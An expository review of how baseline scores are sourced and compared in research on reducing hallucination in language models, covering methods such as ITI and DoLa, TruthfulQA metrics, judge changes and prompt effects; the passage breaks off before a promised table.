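# Comparability of baseline results in hallucination and representation-editing research

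## What a reported gain is and how it is measured

Some of what large language models write is false or has no support in the document or image supplied with the question. Researchers call such output hallucination and have proposed many ways to reduce it without retraining the model. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on these methods and their foundations. A paper that proposes a new method usually reports a score for that method, a score for a baseline, and the difference between them in percentage points, which is the gain. The baseline is either the unmodified model or an earlier method. Whether two papers' gains are comparable depends on how each team produced its two scores and, to a surprising degree, on where the baseline score came from.

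### What the methods do

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Representation editing changes these activations as the model runs, without changing the weights, which are the values set by training. Weight editing instead alters the weights to change particular facts. Steering is a form of representation editing that pushes the activations along a chosen direction, usually by adding a vector. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe two steps, which are finding how the model represents a concept and then using that representation to change its behaviour on new inputs. To find a direction for honesty, for example, a researcher can record the activations when the model is instructed to be honest and when it is instructed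 to lie, then subtract the second set from the first. Adding this direction while the model answers a new question should make an honest answer more likely, provided the direction captures honesty and not an incidental difference between the prompts.

Decoding-time mitigation rescores the possible next tokens after the model has assigned each one a probability and before the decoder chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

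Hallucination detection scores an answer without changing it, and wrong answers should get higher scores. Some detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. Others use the model's activations. Huang points out that agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because a model can repeat a widespread misconception every time.

The steering method that comes up most often below is inference-time intervention (ITI). Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) apply it to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They run the model on questions paired with true and false answers and record each head's output at the last token. For each head, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the true pairs from the false ones. In LLaMA-7B, the probes for many heads do no better than chance, while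 the best reaches 83.3% accuracy. They keep the top heads (48 in their chosen setting) and compute the direction from each head's average "false" activation to its average "true" one. At every token of a new answer, they add α·σ·θ to the head's output, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. The learned directions raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 to 42.3, while random directions, with their strength tuned separately, raised it only to 31.2, so the effect does not come from merely disturbing the model.

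Contrastive decoding compares two predictions of the next token, one from the normal run and one from a weaker or corrupted run, and subtracts the second from the first. Huang gives the general score of a candidate token w at step t as

s_t(w) = a_t log p₊(w) − b_t log p₋(w)

with p₊ for the normal prediction, p₋ for the weak one, and a and b as weights. Set both weights to 1 and suppose the normal run gives token A a probability of 0.50 and token B 0.30, while the weak run gives them 0.40 and 0.05. A scores log(0.50/0.40), about 0.22. B scores log(0.30/0.05), about 1.79, and wins, although the normal run alone would have picked A. The hope is that B reflects something that only the stronger run knows. There is a trap at the bottom of the list: a token with probabilities 0.001 and 0.00001 would score 4.6 and beat them both. The usual remedy is a plausibility constraint, which discards every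 token whose normal probability falls below some fraction of the leading token's. With a fraction of 0.1 the cutoff here is 0.05, and the freak candidate is gone.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gets both predictions from a single model. A model's output stage turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. DoLa also applies that stage to an earlier layer, to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. The paper's example is the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same through the layers, while that of "Olympia", the right answer, rises towards the final layer. Subtracting the early prediction from the final one therefore favours "Olympia". For each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, within a range of layers that the researchers choose using validation data.

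### The gain as a difference of two scores

Let S stand for whatever measure a paper uses. Then

gain = S(method; prompt, decoding, data, judge) − S(baseline; prompt, decoding, data, judge)

The prompt includes any instructions and worked examples before the question. Decoding means greedy or sampled generation, with its temperature and length limit. Data means the test questions and, for a method that learns from examples, the training questions. The judge is the person or model that marks the answers. The formula assumes that both sides use the same underlying model.

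Now let the conditions differ: c on the method's side, c′ on the baseline's. Adding and subtracting S(baseline; c) gives

S(method; c) − S(baseline; c′) = [S(method; c) − S(baseline; c)] + [S(baseline; c) − S(baseline; c′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the method under conditions c. The second is the difference between the baseline's scores under c and c′, which is guaranteed to be zero only if c and c′ are the same. It could be zero under different conditions, but checking this requires running the baseline under c, which provides the matched comparison and makes the other one unnecessary.

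Changing the prompt can shift a baseline score substantially, even when no method is applied. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3 answered 20.4% of them truthfully with the paper's default prompt and 58.1% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, a difference of almost 38 points.

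When effects are small, a small mismatch in the baseline can turn a loss into a gain. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Sun compares every method with a greedy run on the same questions. Sun's version of DoLa scored 60.0% on 200 questions where greedy decoding scored 61.0%, a loss of one point. Most other methods in the same comparison ran on only the first 100 questions, where greedy decoding scored 59.0%. Subtracting that score from DoLa's 60.0% would give a gain of one point.

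It is sometimes unclear whether a setting belongs to the method or to the conditions of the comparison. For example, Chuang and colleagues generate with a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens the model has already used, because DoLa tends to repeat itself in long outputs. If the baseline also has the penalty, the comparison isolates the effect of contrasting layers; otherwise, it measures the combined effect of the contrast and the penalty. Either comparison is legitimate as long as the paper makes clear which one was used.

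Even when a method and its baseline are tested under identical conditions, the gain holds only for those conditions. Huang lists gains from DoLa, ITI and a search-based method together but does not rank them by size, because each was measured in its own paper's setup.

### The measures

TruthfulQA has two kinds of score, one for answers the model writes and one for multiple choice. For multiple choice, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each listed answer, given the prompt and the question. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for truthful_qa* states that the MC1 list has exactly one correct answer and the MC2 list may have several. MC1 is the share of questions on which the correct answer gets the highest probability. MC2 is the total probability of the correct answers divided by the total for all listed answers, averaged over questions. A later post by the benchmark's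 creators, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, notes that many evaluators now show the model all the options at once and ask it to pick one. This is a different test, though it often goes by the same name.

In the generation version of TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer and a judge marks it for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. "No comment" is therefore truthful but uninformative. Since a model could score 100% for truthfulness by refusing every question, papers combine the two marks. True*Info multiplies the truthful rate by the informative rate, while the both-labels variant counts the answers that are both truthful and informative.

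True*Info, the product of the truthful and informative rates, can differ from the share of answers that earn both labels. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are refusals (truthful, uninformative) and 50 are confident falsehoods (informative, untruthful). True*Info is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but no answer earns both labels. The product treats the labels as independent, while refusals make them negatively correlated. Lin and colleagues combined the scores for each answer and then averaged them, which gives the both-labels share when the labels are yes-or-no. Chuang and colleagues title their column "%Truth*Info", but its numbers are not products of the two rates. For unmodified LLaMA-33B, they report 62.5% truthful and 69.0% informative, whose product is 43.1%, and a combined score of 31.7%. Huang reads the combined score as the share of answers with both labels.

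Models that take images need other measures, such as POPE, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Evaluators score the answers by accuracy or by F1, which balances missed objects against false alarms. They can pick the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture, and this choice affects the test's difficulty. A tendency to answer "yes" can by itself raise or lower a model's score, so Huang recommends also reporting the share of "yes" answers.

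CHAIR scores a model's free-form captions in two ways. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIR_s is the share of captions with at least one such object. If one caption mentions four objects, one of which is not in the image, and a second mentions six that are all in the image, CHAIR_i is 10% and CHAIR_s is 50%. Lower is better, so a successful method produces a negative gain. Shorter captions also tend to lower both numbers, whether or not the model recognizes objects more accurately.

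The standard measure for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one. Three hallucinated and four correct answers form twelve pairs, and a detector that orders nine of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC requires no cutoff between "flag" and "pass", but a person or an automated method must first decide which answers were hallucinated, and that decision takes the judge's place in the formula.

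### One question, scored both ways

The multiple-choice lists on Hugging Face include the question "It is illegal to drive in the UK if you are wearing what?" The correct MC1 answer is "I have no comment." The false answers include one about flip-flops and one about swimsuits. The MC2 list adds two more correct answers, "Unknown." and "Most clothing is legal to wear when driving."

Suppose a model's normalised probabilities over the MC2 list are 0.40 for "I have no comment", 0.05 for each of the other two correct answers, 0.20 for flip-flops, and 0.30 spread over the remaining false answers, with none of them above 0.15. The correct MC1 answer ranks first, so the model gets full marks for the question on MC1, but it scores 0.50 on MC2. If the same model then writes freely and answers "I have no comment", the judge marks the answer truthful but uninformative, so it doesn't add to the count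 of answers that are both truthful and informative.

A second model could instead fail MC1 by giving the flip-flops sentence a higher probability than "I have no comment", but, when writing freely, answer that no particular garment is illegal as long as the driver can work the controls. That answer is on neither list, so it doesn't affect the MC1 score, but a judge would very likely mark it truthful and informative. A method that turned the first model into the second would lose a point on MC1 and gain one on judged generation.

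Chuang and colleagues give an example in which LLaMA-33B, asked about the effects of red shoes, replied that it had no comment. The judge marked this answer truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, the model claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide, and the judge marked that answer informative but untruthful. Neither answer adds to the count of answers that are both truthful and informative.

### The results of 2023

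Li and colleagues reported that ITI raised the True*Info score of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. They learned ITI's directions on one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other, with a fine-tuned GPT-3 judging the answers. The plain truthful rate rose by about as much, from 32.7% to 66.6%. Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 points from DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA. Both papers also report MC1 for the same models, and the changes in MC1 are rather different.

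| Model and method | Generation score | Gain | MC1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ITI | 32.5 → 65.1 | +32.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 | +4.1 |
| Vicuna, ITI | 51.5 → 74.0 | +22.5 | 33.3 → 38.9 | +5.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, DoLa | 26.9 → 40.8 | +13.9 | 25.6 → 32.2 | +6.6 |
| LLaMA-13B, DoLa | 32.4 → 44.6 | +12.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | +0.6 |
| LLaMA-33B, DoLa | 31.7 → 49.1 | +17.4 | 31.7 → 30.5 | −1.2 |
| LLaMA-65B, DoLa | 34.8 → 49.2 | +14.4 | 30.8 → 31.1 | +0.3 |

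DoLa's largest gain in generation was on LLaMA-33B, the only model whose MC1 score it lowered. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop to MC1 being a winner-takes-all measure that fluctuates more than the others. They may be right, but DoLa also lowered the model's truthful rate in generation, from 62.5% to 56.4%, while raising its informative rate from 69.0% to 92.4%. Much of the gain in generation comes from the model answering questions that it used to decline.

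The size of the gain also depends on how the combined score is computed. Multiplying DoLa's published truthful and informative rates, instead of counting the answers judged both truthful and informative, reduces the four gains to between 9 and 12 points. On LLaMA-33B, the gain drops from 17.4 to 9.0 points with the same answers and judge.

All of these models date from 2023. Sun tested two newer ones under plain greedy decoding. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 61.1% of TruthfulQA's questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 76.1%. Sun used a different judge, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table above, but they suggest that newer models score roughly as high without modification as Alpaca did with ITI.

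## Copied, rerun and reimplemented baselines

Papers on steering usually report scores for the unmodified model and earlier methods alongside their own results. A research team can copy these baseline scores from an earlier paper, rerun the earlier method with the original code or a released checkpoint (a saved set of model weights), or reimplement the method in its own code.

Copying a baseline result requires no new experiments, but the number reflects the earlier paper's prompt, judge, data split and software. Differences between that setup and the new paper's make up the second bracket in the formula for the gain, which a matched comparison sets to zero. Copying also rules out a question-by-question comparison unless the earlier team released its answers. Rerunning can put both methods under the same conditions if the old code still runs and the models and judges it calls still exist.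 Reimplementing removes the dependence on old code, but the new version may lack a detail that made the rival method work, and the team has little incentive to look for it.

The unmodified model has no method to rewrite, so one might expect papers to agree on its score. They often don't.

### The same model in different papers

LLaMA-7B, released in 2023, appears in the tables of many later papers. ITI uses one direction per attention head. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) learns several perpendicular directions per head and trains its probes on answers cut off at random points. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) shifts an activation further the less truthful a probe scores it. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of contrastive decoding in which the weak run makes selected heads spread their attention evenly over the text. *REAL*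 (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steers much as ITI does but chooses the heads with a small neural network instead of a linear probe.

The table below gives the percentage scores these papers report for two unmodified models. The generation score is either True*Info or the share of answers labelled both true and informative.

| Model | Printed by | Generation | MC1 | MC2 | Judge and prompt for generation |
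|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Li and colleagues | 30.5 | | | fine-tuned GPT-3, default TruthfulQA prompt |
| LLaMA-7B | Chuang and colleagues | 26.9 | 25.6 | 40.6 | fine-tuned GPT-3, default TruthfulQA prompt |
| LLaMA-7B | Chen and colleagues | 29.6 | 25.6 | | fine-tuned GPT judge |
| LLaMA-7B | Wang and colleagues | 23.1 | 25.3 | 40.1 | replacement judge, davinci-002 |
| LLaMA-7B | Jiang and colleagues | | 23.6 | 41.2 | |
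| LLaMA-7B | Zhan and colleagues | | 25.5 | 40.5 | |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Chen and colleagues | 58.6 | 33.7 | | fine-tuned GPT judge |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Wang and colleagues | 48.6 | 33.8 | 51.1 | replacement judge, davinci-002 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Zhan and colleagues | 1.75 | 28.5 | 43.4 | gpt-5-mini with a custom prompt |

These all appear to be the teams' own runs. Li and colleagues also give, in a footnote, the 29% that LLaMA's developers had published.

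Truth Forest's best variant, which keeps a single direction per head, scores 63.2% on LLaMA-7B, a gain of 33.6 points over the baseline in its own paper. The gain would be 32.7 points over the baseline printed in ITI's paper, 36.3 over DoLa's and 40.1 over adaptive steering's. The same score therefore gives gains that differ by up to 7.4 points, depending on the baseline. This mismatch does not show that any baseline is wrong, since each may be correct for the setup that produced it.

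Part of the mismatch may come from how the papers combine the truthful and informative labels. Chuang and colleagues counted the answers that had both labels. If they had instead multiplied their truthful rate (30.4%) by their informative rate (96.3%), LLaMA-7B would have scored 29.3%, only 0.3 points below the figure Chen and colleagues report in *Truth Forest*. The name True*Info suggests that Chen and colleagues did multiply the two rates, in which case the papers' underlying results for the model are almost the same.

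The 23.1% in *Adaptive Activation Steering* is probably due more to the judge. OpenAI had retired the original judge models, so Wang and colleagues used davinci-002, the replacement OpenAI recommended. They warn that their scores differ from ITI's for this reason. Their paper shares two authors with *Truth Forest*, so the rest of the setup is likely to be similar. MC1, which needs no judge, is nearly the same in both papers (25.3% and 25.6%).

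Adding a constant would not correct for the new judge, because the drop in generation score differs between models. Compared with *Truth Forest*, the score is 5.6 points lower for Alpaca, 6.5 for LLaMA-7B, 8.9 for Vicuna and 10.0 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The reasons differ too. The truthful rate drops from 30.6% to 24.0% on LLaMA-7B, but only from 63.0% to 61.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so most of the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat must come from the informativeness label.

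*REAL* reports an extremely low baseline of 1.75%. Its judge, gpt-5-mini, is instructed to mark correct but terse answers, such as "No, that's false", as uninformative, and only 5.3% of the unmodified model's answers count as informative. Truth Forest scores 76.7% on the same model, a gain of 18.1 points over its own baseline. Measured against *REAL*'s baseline, the gain would be about 75 points.

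Multiple-choice scores vary less, as expected, since they don't depend on a judge. LLaMA-7B's MC2 stays between 40.1% and 41.2% in four papers. The exception is Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which *REAL* reports an MC1 of 28.5%, more than five points below the other two figures for that model. This is almost identical to the scores that Wang and colleagues (28.4%) and Jiang and colleagues (28.5%) report for the base version of Llama-2-7B. A different prompt or a mix-up of the two versions could explain this, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell. The REAL method reaches an MC1 of 37.0% on the chat model, which is 8.5 points above the baseline in its own paper but only 3.2 above the one in *Adaptive Activation Steering*.

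### ITI and DoLa as rivals

Scores for earlier methods vary for the same reasons and a few others. The next table lists scores for ITI and DoLa from several papers. One of these papers, *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), introduces a method that contrasts the model's normal run with one in which the attention heads that retrieve information from the text are switched off.

| Rival | Printed by | Model and measure | Unmodified | With rival | Gain | Origin of the rival's score |
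|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Li and colleagues, trained on 5% of questions | LLaMA-7B, generation | 30.5 | 43.5 | +13.0 | original paper |
| ITI | Li and colleagues, trained on half | LLaMA-7B, generation | 30.5 | 42.3 | +11.8 | original paper |
| ITI | Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, generation | 26.9 | 43.5 | +16.6 | apparently copied |
| ITI | Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, generation | 29.6 | 42.1 | +12.5 | own run |
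| ITI | Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, generation | 23.1 | 29.9 | +6.8 | own run |
| DoLa | Chuang and colleagues, main result | LLaMA-7B, MC2 | 40.6 | 63.8 | +23.2 | original paper |
| DoLa | Chuang and colleagues, with final softmax | LLaMA-7B, MC2 | 40.6 | 52.2 | +11.6 | original paper |
| DoLa | Jiang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, MC2 | 41.2 | 52.2 | +11.0 | apparently own run |
| DoLa | Zhan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, MC2 | 43.4 | 50.5 | +7.1 | unclear |
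| DoLa | Gema and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MC2 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 0.0 | original code |

### Copied numbers

DoLa's paper lists ITI's score of 43.5% in the same column as the unmodified model's 26.9%. Chuang and colleagues probably copied the ITI score, since it exactly matches the one in ITI's own paper and ITI's row is blank for most other measures. Comparing the two scores in the column gives ITI a gain of 16.6 points, 3.6 more than ITI's own paper reported.

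The mismatch in baselines affects which method looks better. ITI has a higher raw score than DoLa (43.5% to 40.8%), but DoLa has the larger gain over the baseline in each method's own paper (13.9 points to 13.0), though neither ranking comes from a matched comparison.

*Truth Forest* uses a dagger to mark results from other authors. One of these is the 33.4% for contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labelled examples. The same figure appears in ITI's paper, where the baseline was 30.5% and the gain was 2.9 points. Against the 29.6% baseline in *Truth Forest*, the gain becomes 3.8 points. The difference is small, and readers can use the dagger to find the original baseline and correct for it.

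A copied score can also appear under a different model's name. Jiang and colleagues report an MC1 of 28.15% and an MC2 of 54.87% for contrastive decoding on "LLaMA2-7b", with a star marking both as taken from previous research. *REAL* lists the same pair under Llama-2-7B-Chat, in a table that has a separate column for the base model. The effect attributed to contrastive decoding depends on which label is right. Compared with the base model's unmodified scores in *HICD* (28.5% and 43.3%), contrastive decoding barely changes MC1 and raises MC2 by 11.6 points. Compared with the chat model's scores in *Adaptive Activation Steering* (33.8% and 51.1%), it lowers MC1 by 5.7 points and raises MC2 by only 3.8.

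Contrastive decoding raises a further problem because it uses two models, and either could serve as the baseline. *DoLa* reports a result for contrasting LLaMA-13B with the weaker LLaMA-7B and lists it under LLaMA-13B, where the MC1 of 24.4% is a loss of 3.9 points. *HICD* has a row named "13b-CD" whose three multiple-choice scores match those in *DoLa* to a tenth of a point, which suggests the same pair of models. But *HICD* lists the row under LLaMA-7B, so the same 24.4% looks like a gain of 0.8 points.

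### Rerunning old code

Rerunning a baseline can greatly change a comparison. Adaptive steering scores 42.3% on LLaMA-7B, the same score that ITI got in its own paper when trained on half the questions. If Wang and colleagues had copied that number, their method would have shown no advantage. Instead, they ran ITI under the new judge, where it scored 29.9%, giving their method a 12.4-point advantage. They also searched for the best settings separately for each rival direction, which makes it less likely that poor settings lowered ITI's score.

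A team that reruns ITI in 2026 can use the original steering code, but it cannot score the answers with the judges ITI used in 2023. When Zhan and colleagues ran their evaluation for *REAL*, the davinci-002 judges that had replaced ITI's were also being phased out, and the team switched to gpt-5-mini.

The steering code in *honest_llama*, the code repository for the ITI paper, also changed in September 2024, when likenneth moved it to a new software library for editing activations. According to the notes, the old and new libraries give similar results, but the older scripts, kept in a separate folder, are recommended for replicating the paper. Users must also fine-tune their own truthfulness and informativeness judges through OpenAI, so two teams with identical copies of the repository could have slightly different judges.

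The repository also hosts a later replication. In August 2024, Justin Ji reran ITI on a range of LLaMA models, posted results for the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families, and released versions of the models with ITI built in. The released models are convenient baselines because they run like any other model, but Ji cautions that they are not exactly equivalent to ITI. The original method shifts activations while the model generates its answer. The released models store the shift as a bias, a constant added to a layer's output, so it affects every token, including those in the prompt. Ji suggests applying the biases only after the prompt to stay closer to the original.

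Gema and colleagues used these released models as their ITI baseline and ran them with greedy decoding. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of TruthfulQA answers with both labels rose from 44.6% to 66.1%, above the 53.0% of their own best variant. On the 70B model, the share fell from 66.5% to 56.9%. This drop is consistent with a report by Wang and colleagues that steering works less well on models above 7B because larger models more often reply that they have no comment. They cite results in the ITI repository that agree.

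With ITI built in, the 8B model's factual consistency score for summaries of news articles fell from 47.6 to 34.4. The prompt contains the whole article, so the built-in shift acts on far more text than the original method would, which may have contributed to the fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 70B model, with the shift built in the same way, kept its score of 61.3. Applying the shift only after the prompt would show how much of the loss comes from ITI itself and how much from the released version.

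### Reimplementing a rival

Including or omitting the final softmax in DoLa, a single line of code, can change a baseline. DoLa contrasts layers to give each candidate token w a score F(w), which is not yet a probability. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities. On the log scale, it subtracts log Z from each score, where Z is the sum of exp F(v) over all tokens v. Because Z differs from one position to the next, the subtractions over a whole answer add up to a different total for each answer being compared, which can change the answers' ranking and relative weight.

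Chuang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B did better on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test without the final softmax, so they left it out for that test only. Removing it raised MC1 only from 31.9% to 32.2%, but raised MC2 from 52.2% to 63.8%. The main results table lists the higher MC2 score, and the comparison is in an appendix.

In *HICD*, DoLa scores 31.95% on MC1 and 52.21% on MC2, which matches the version with the softmax. HICD scores 53.7% on MC2, 1.5 points above this DoLa score and 10.1 points below the one in DoLa's main results. There is a good case for using the softmax, because MC2 is by definition a ratio of probabilities. But a reader who knows only DoLa's main results would think that Jiang and colleagues had weakened the baseline.

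Hugging Face's Transformers software library includes a second implementation of DoLa. Gema and colleagues use it for written answers and the original DoLa code for multiple choice, so one row of their results covers two implementations. Neither shows a gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the Transformers version, the share of answers with both labels falls from 44.6% to 43.7% or 43.5%, depending on which layers DoLa contrasts. With the original code, MC1 falls from 39.4% to 39.1% or 38.7%. Because the original code does no better, a faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that DoLa's gains on LLaMA do not carry over to this newer model.

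The choice of baseline variant can matter as much as the code. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, ITI scores 29.9% with its usual direction, from average false to average true activations, and 27.6% with a direction taken from the probe's weights. The main comparison includes both. The breakdown of where the improvement comes from starts from the 27.6% version, which the paper describes as consistent with ITI. That starting point is natural because the new method also uses probe weights by default, but it makes the total improvement 14.7 points instead of 12.4.

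### A recent claim of large gains over ITI

*REAL* (ICLR 2026) reports an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI and a maximum of 81.5%. Zhan and colleagues evidently reran ITI, since they give its scores on seven models, most of them newer than ITI, and test it with different intervention strengths and numbers of heads. They report DoLa scores on only two models and contrastive decoding scores on one, so they may have copied those scores from earlier papers.

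The rerun makes the comparison with ITI much more trustworthy than a copied number would, but the 81.5% figure still needs careful interpretation. It comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where MC1 is 44.4% with REAL, 24.5% with ITI and 40.2% for the unmodified model. ITI therefore lowered MC1 by nearly 16 points, which accounts for most of REAL's lead over it. REAL's gain over the unmodified model is 4.2 points. ITI also lowered MC1 on three of the other six models.

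Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on Qwen and Llama-3.1 because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. Some evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the same design and the released ITI version that Gema and colleagues tested raised its MC1 from 39.4% to 43.7%. In *REAL*, ITI lowered the MC1 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.6% to 36.7%. The released model may have had an easier test, since ITI's directions come from TruthfulQA itself. Still, the two results do not show whether ITI itself fails on models with this design or only the rerun in *REAL* does.

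The settings do not seem to have favoured REAL overall. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI's main score of 32.8% rises to 35.2% at a lower strength, while REAL's score rises from 37.0% to 42.8% when its strength changes. REAL's lead therefore grows from 4.2 to 7.6 points when each method has its best setting.

Zhan and colleagues could run LoFiT, which learns its steering vectors by fine-tuning, on only three Llama models because its official code does not support Llama-3 or Qwen. On those three models, LoFiT scores between 54.5% and 59.6% on MC1, while REAL with ITI's vectors scores between 34.3% and 39.3%. Using REAL to choose the heads for LoFiT adds 1.3 to 1.5 points to LoFiT's score. On Qwen, where the largest relative gains appear, ITI is the only earlier method in the comparison.

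### Audits in other fields

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models. It compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with scores published elsewhere, and found that most of the papers had reported too low a score. If the final score is correct, a starting score that is five points too low makes the reported gain five points too high.

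*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve fluid-related equations better than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 (79%) had compared their method with a weak baseline, such as a numerical solver much slower than the best available.

Running the baseline oneself did not prevent either problem. In the reinforcement-learning audit, comparison with a result from elsewhere revealed the weak baseline, so a published score can be a useful check on a rerun even when it is a poor substitute for one.

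Neither audit covers steering or counts copied baselines, and their rates may not apply to this literature. The papers compared above cannot be used to estimate a rate either, because they happen to report the same models and competing methods and are not a random sample. A proper count would require selecting steering papers systematically and recording where each baseline number came from. Measuring how much the copied numbers distort the gains would then require rerunning those baselines.

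## Prompts, refusals and answer formats

A team that runs its own baseline still has to choose the text that precedes each question and the required answer format. These choices can change the baseline's score by more than most methods do, and can change which method scores best.

### The text around the question

TruthfulQA's default prompt consists of trivia questions with answers, which differ from the benchmark's own questions in style and content. Lin and colleagues recommend it for comparisons, but they also tried five alternatives on GPT-3, including no prompt. The long-form prompt makes the model answer as if in a blog post, the helpful prompt instructs it to be truthful, and the harmful prompt contains example answers that a conspiracy theorist might give. Human evaluators judged the results.

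| Prompt for GPT-3 | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Default | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| None | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Long-form | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| Chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Helpful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

The helpful prompt produces far more truthful answers than the default, but more than a third of its answers are uninformative, so it leads by only 3.2 points in the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. Deleting the prompt raises that share by 5.2 points over the default.

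Example questions from the benchmark itself have a different effect. Li and colleagues put questions and answers from TruthfulQA in LLaMA-7B's prompt, which raised True*Info from 30.5% to 49.5%. The truthful rate was also 49.5%, so practically every answer must have been informative. ITI added 13.0 points to the score without these examples and 1.9 points with them. Both gains come from matched comparisons, and neither is *the* effect of ITI. (Lin and colleagues did not design TruthfulQA for prompts with its own questions in them, and suspect that such scores overstate how truthful a model is elsewhere.)

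Evaluators of instruction-tuned models also choose whether to put the question inside the model's chat template or present it as plain text in TruthfulQA's question-and-answer layout. The chat template is the fixed conversation layout used in training, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The model receives different tokens in each format, so it may assign different probabilities to the same answer.

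### Permission to refuse

The standard TruthfulQA prompt also allows the model to answer "I have no comment". In tests by Chuang and colleagues, the unmodified LLaMA 7B model refused 2.9% of questions this way and the 33B model refused 38.1%. DoLa cut the 33B model's refusals to 8.2%, while contrastive decoding raised them to 62.7%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that contrastive decoding raises refusals because the 33B model follows instructions better than the 7B model it is contrasted with. Subtracting the 7B model's predictions amplifies that difference and makes the reply suggested in the prompt more likely.

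In the same table, the combined scores for contrastive decoding seem to come from a different formula than those for the unmodified models and DoLa. The scores for the unmodified models and DoLa count answers with both labels, while all three contrastive decoding scores equal the product of the truthful and informative rates (on LLaMA-33B, 81.5% × 45.0% = 36.7%). Nearly every answer from the unmodified models earned at least one label, so the share with both is almost exactly the sum of the two rates minus 100%. If that also holds for contrastive decoding, its combined share on LLaMA-33B is about 26.5%, and the reported gain of 5.0 points becomes a loss of about 5. On LLaMA-65B, a gain of 8.6 points becomes a loss of about 2.

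Prompts can also push much harder towards refusal. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) includes the instruction to "reply 'I have no comment' unless you are completely certain of the answer". The model's task there was to label a given answer true or false, so the format did not allow this reply. In a generation test, the same instruction could produce a high truthful rate with no change to the model.

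Steering can also raise or lower the refusal rate. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering with ITI made answers more truthful but less helpful, and they tracked the loss of helpfulness by counting "I have no comment" answers. On Vicuna, ITI raised the truthful rate by 33.0 points but True*Info by only 22.5. By contrast, Gema and colleagues found that ITI lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 43.94% to 25.46% in their setup.

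Gema and colleagues also scored only the questions that each version of the model answered. Of these answers, 60.04% were both truthful and informative for the unmodified model, compared with 79.47% with ITI. They warn against using such figures to rank decoding methods, because each method answers a different set of questions. Part of an apparent gain may therefore come from a change in which questions the model refuses.

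The percentages imply that the unmodified model answered 458 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and got 275 right in both respects, while ITI answered 609 and got 484 right. If ITI answered the same 458 questions plus 151 new ones, it must have improved some of the old answers, because even 151 perfect new answers would have raised the share to only 70%. But ITI may have declined questions that the unmodified model had got wrong, in which case the rise to 79.47% could come entirely from a different selection of questions. A table showing what happened to each question would distinguish these two cases.

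The headline scores also include some replies that were counted as refusals. The 275 good answers are 33.7% of all questions, but the paper reports a combined score of 44.55%, or 364 questions, for the unmodified model. The other 89 must be replies that counted as refusals and still earned both labels. Either the judge marked plain refusals as informative, or the refusal count includes replies that went on to say something useful. The last column below leaves these replies out by multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers with both labels. DeCoRe-entropy contrasts more strongly when the model is uncertain, and the "lite" variant uses a smaller model for the weak run.

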